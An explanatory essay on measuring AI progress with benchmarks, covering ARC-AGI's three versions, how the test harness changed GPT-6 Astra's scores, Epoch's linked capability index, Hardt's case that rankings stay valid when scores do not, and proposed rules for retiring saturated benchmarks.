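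A task's difficulty depends on the system's starting state because a developer who knows the task may have prepared the system for it, even if the task is new to the system. The result also depends on which tasks are included and how they are weighted. Chollet chose tasks that matter to people, but he doesn't claim that this gives the only correct definition of intelligence.

A practical test has to be designed to control priors and experience. Chollet wanted tasks that need only "core knowledge", the assumptions about objects, agents with goals, small numbers and basic geometry that people seem to be born with. He also said testers shouldn't use such a test on AI systems with more extensive priors, which a language model trained on much of the web almost certainly has.

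### Three versions of ARC-AGI

In the original ARC-AGI, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, recounts the benchmark's history. The winner of the first contest, in 2020, got about 20% right by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models did badly for years, even as they grew larger, until OpenAI's o1 and o3 began to reason at length before answering.

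ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, kept the same format, but its puzzles required more steps. People took about 300 seconds per puzzle instead of 30. The best entry in that year's contest scored 24%, partly by training on artificial puzzles.

The foundation thinks training on similar puzzles has since let leading models get around both versions of the test. A developer can have a model invent puzzles of this kind, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning, perhaps millions of times. The private test puzzles stay secret, but they are similar to the public ones, so the model has practised on something close to them. Such a model resembles Chollet's stored-situations program, with reasoning steps in place of moves.

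As evidence, the foundation cites a trace in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly translated numbers into ARC's colours, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. This shows that the model had learned the format, which is widely available online, but not that Google trained it on a vast number of similar puzzles, deliberately or not.

ARC-AGI-3 changed the format in March 2026, which *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) calls the first major change since 2019. The solver now plays small games on a 64-by-64 grid, without instructions, and has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. Each game has at least six levels. *Schema* (2026) counts 25 public games, 55 "semi-private" ones for official tests and 55 private ones for competitions. To keep the games distinct, the designers checked whether one short program could solve two of them. If that program was less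 than half the combined length of two separate solutions, the games were probably too similar.

The score compares a system's actions with a human baseline, the median among people who completed the level. When the system needs more actions than that, its credit is

credit for a level = (human actions ÷ system's actions)²

If the baseline is 40 actions, a system that takes 60 gets 44% of the credit, one that takes 80 gets 25%, and one that takes 120 gets 11%, so blind trial and error lowers the score sharply. Later levels count for more. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) explains that only actions in the game count, and a system may compute for any length of time between them. This makes the indicator almost the opposite of E0, which penalizes every token of thought.

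### One model with two scores

When *ARC-AGI-3* came out, leading systems scored below 1%. GPT-6 Astra's September results, published by ARC Prize in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, depend heavily on the harness, the software around a model during a test. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and it let Astra carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter harness used features that OpenAI had designed for Astra to also preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compress long histories.

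| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

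The harness mattered more than the reasoning setting. Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, a score from the Standard harness. In that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still a very large gain. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported that retained reasoning and compression tripled Sol's score.

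ARC Prize now reports both results because they suit different comparisons. The Standard harness is better for comparing companies, since the Provider Adapter wouldn't be the same test for another company's model. The Provider Adapter is arguably fairer for comparing Astra with people, who don't lose their train of thought between moves.

Scores on other benchmarks also depend on the set-up, though ARC-AGI-3 is an extreme case. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, changing only the harness moved SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* found that the biggest source of errors is faults at the services that run models for customers. GLM-4.6 scored about 80% on GPQA Diamond through some services and under 40% through others. If nobody records the set-up,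 a trend over several years could easily include set-up effects of this size.

In the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to distinguish people from machines for longer. In OpenAI's announcement, Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, called the result a step change in how efficiently a model learns.

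That conclusion holds for learning during the game, which is only part of Chollet's formula. The action count measures experience with the new game and leaves out Astra's prior knowledge and training. Twenty-five games were public for months before Astra's release, and anyone could have written thousands more in the same style. Outsiders don't know whether OpenAI did. If it did, the low action counts would partly reflect practice on similar games, as the foundation suspects for the earlier versions. The result would be much more impressive without that practice, but the score would be the same.

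The result is also a poor guide to cost. Averaged over 55 games, the run that scored 62.7% cost about $475 per game and the run that scored 99.9% cost about $340, while the human testers cost roughly $13 per attempt before bonuses. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the three versions, reports that systems with similar accuracy can differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency.

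A newer objection, from *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (November 2026), is that perception, not planning, determines scores on ARC-AGI-3. The benchmark's designers meant to test reasoning and keep perception easy. If the objection is right, some of the progress since March may have come from models getting better at reading the grid.

ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence, and it is working on the next version of ARC-AGI, which may test open-ended invention. It says it aims to measure the remaining gap between people and machines, so it expects to need new tests as that gap changes. This is a reasonable way to find out what systems still can't do, but it makes ARC-AGI a poor measure of long-term progress, because a score of 24% on version 2 can't be compared with 62.7% on version 3.

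### Why keep an old test

We can measure change only if something stays fixed. If this year's pupils do better than last year's on a different exam, we can't tell whether the pupils have improved or the exam is easier. Chollet criticizes benchmarks but credits them with much of the field's progress because they are reproducible and the same for everyone.

Companies make the problem worse when they choose which results to publish. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) observe in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* that press releases and company blogs have largely replaced peer-reviewed papers as the place where builders establish how good their models are, using benchmarks they pick themselves. If the selection changes with each release, a reader can't tell whether a company dropped a benchmark because it had become uninformative or because the new model did badly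 on it.

Exam boards deal with this by repeating some questions, called anchor items, in successive exams. If two groups of pupils do equally well on the anchors but the second group does worse on everything else, the second exam was probably harder, and the board can adjust the marks. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same idea with whole benchmarks. Few models have scores on every benchmark, but many have scores on several, and these overlaps put the benchmarks on one scale.

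A simplified example shows how the link works. Model A scores 90% on an old test and 50% on a new one. In log-odds, these scores are 2.2 and 0, so the new test is harder by 2.2. Model B has taken only the new test and scores 75%, or 1.1 in log-odds. B is therefore 1.1 above A, so we would expect it to score 3.3 on the old test, or about 96%. That is near the old test's ceiling, and we can estimate it without giving B the test.

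This works only if the tests measure roughly the same thing. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) reports that benchmark scores are highly correlated across subjects, and that the index also tracked METR's time horizons closely until those became saturated. But Epoch isn't sure why. One general capability may underlie all the scores, or companies may work on every subject before each release. In the second case, the index would mislead as soon as a company concentrated on one subject.

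The links can also carry errors forward. If newer models have memorised the old test, the calculation will give the wrong difficulty for the new one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which describes the method, includes external results in which different models often used different harnesses.

A linked scale may still not show how fast progress is. *General capability*, an essay on measuring AI progress, argues that benchmarks may rank models without showing how far apart they are. Suppose three successive models score 1, 2 and 3 on one scale, and 1, 4 and 9 on another that squares the numbers. Both scales give the same order, but progress is steady on the first and accelerating on the second. This matters for Epoch's index, which Epoch considers very useful for detecting acceleration. A change in the trend on an unchanged scale is evidence that something happened. To know how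 much it matters, we need to link the scale to something outside the tests, such as completed work, and Epoch would like to find such a link.

### What rankings can still deliver

Computer scientist Moritz Hardt thinks benchmarks were never good at measuring exact amounts. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems), he calls them "the mistake that made machine learning", because researchers broke statistical rules by reusing public test sets for years, yet the field still progressed. He thinks this worked because the models' rankings stayed valid even though their scores did not.

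The best evidence comes from ImageNet, the dominant image-recognition benchmark of the 2010s. Researchers built ImageNot, a deliberately different collection of noisy web images that matches ImageNet only in size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order by accuracy as they had on ImageNet. The accuracy scores generally don't transfer, even between similar collections.

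Hardt acknowledges that language models have weakened this defence. In the ImageNet experiments, everyone trained their models on the same data. Now each company trains on different text, so one model may have had much more training relevant to a test than another. Hardt compares this to two students, the weaker of whom gets the better mark by cramming.

His remedy is to give every model the same preparation. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, trained each model further on the same task-specific data before testing it, and rankings that had conflicted then largely agreed. In the 2025 version of the paper, a single component accounted for 85% of the variance across models. The researchers speculated that the smaller components in ordinary test results reflect how much each model had trained for each kind of task. This approach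 also accepts that models will see similar items, rather than trying to prevent it. But outsiders can't apply it to most commercial models, and it measures what a model could do after further training, whereas most users want to know what it does now.

When a ranking combines many tasks, adding weaker models can also change the order of the leaders, even if the leaders themselves haven't changed. In an invented example, models get a point for each rival they beat on a task. A beats B on two tasks and loses on the third, so A leads by 2 to 1. Two weaker models are then added. They come last on the first two tasks but finish between B and A on the third, so B now leads by 7 to 6. Hardt reports that adding weak models can reorder the leaders on popular multi-task benchmarks.

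He also doubts that model judges can replace people. Statistical methods can use some human answers to correct a judge's bias. But when the new model is at least as good as the judge, even the best correction helps no more than doubling the number of human answers would.

Quanta Magazine's interview *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (16 October 2026) summarises its interviewee's position on benchmarking as "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable". It makes a persuasive case for using benchmarks to choose between models or training methods, but helps less with claims about understanding. To say that a model understands a subject, we need to know what it can do, and the best of ten models may still understand very little. A stable ranking also doesn't show what it is based on. Desai and colleagues, for example, found that reasoning and knowledge benchmarks ranked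 models in much the same way.

### Fresh items and rules for retirement

Benchmark makers usually protect against contamination by keeping test items secret. Epoch shows model outputs for only ten public FrontierMath questions and requires visitors to pass a check before reading its logs for other benchmarks, so that automated programs don't collect the logs for training. But secrecy means fewer outsiders can look for faulty items, and testers still have to send the questions to a company's servers to test a commercial model. Secrecy also gives little protection if developers can generate similar items, so *ARC-AGI-3* recommends that private items differ in kind from the public examples.

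Testers can also keep writing new items. In a dynamic benchmark, they look for questions that the current models fail, train new models on them, and repeat. This should prevent saturation, but *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems) reports a proof that progress can stall after a few rounds. New items also have unknown difficulty, so testers need anchors to compare results over time.

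Since no set of indicators stays valid forever, its makers should say in advance when they will stop using it. Otherwise a company can drop a benchmark when the results become embarrassing, or keep advertising one that has stopped working. One possible threshold is when the leading models succeed on about 93% of items. At that point, item information falls to a quarter of its maximum, and the error in an ability estimate is twice as large as at 50%. The makers could also require an independent audit whenever so few failures remain that faulty items could explain them. Such a rule would have caught the problems in SWE-bench Verified earlier.

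Testers shouldn't delete an indicator when they retire it. For a while, they should run the old and new sets on the same models, with the same harness and the same version of any judge, and publish both results. This is harder to do later because a company may have withdrawn the older models.
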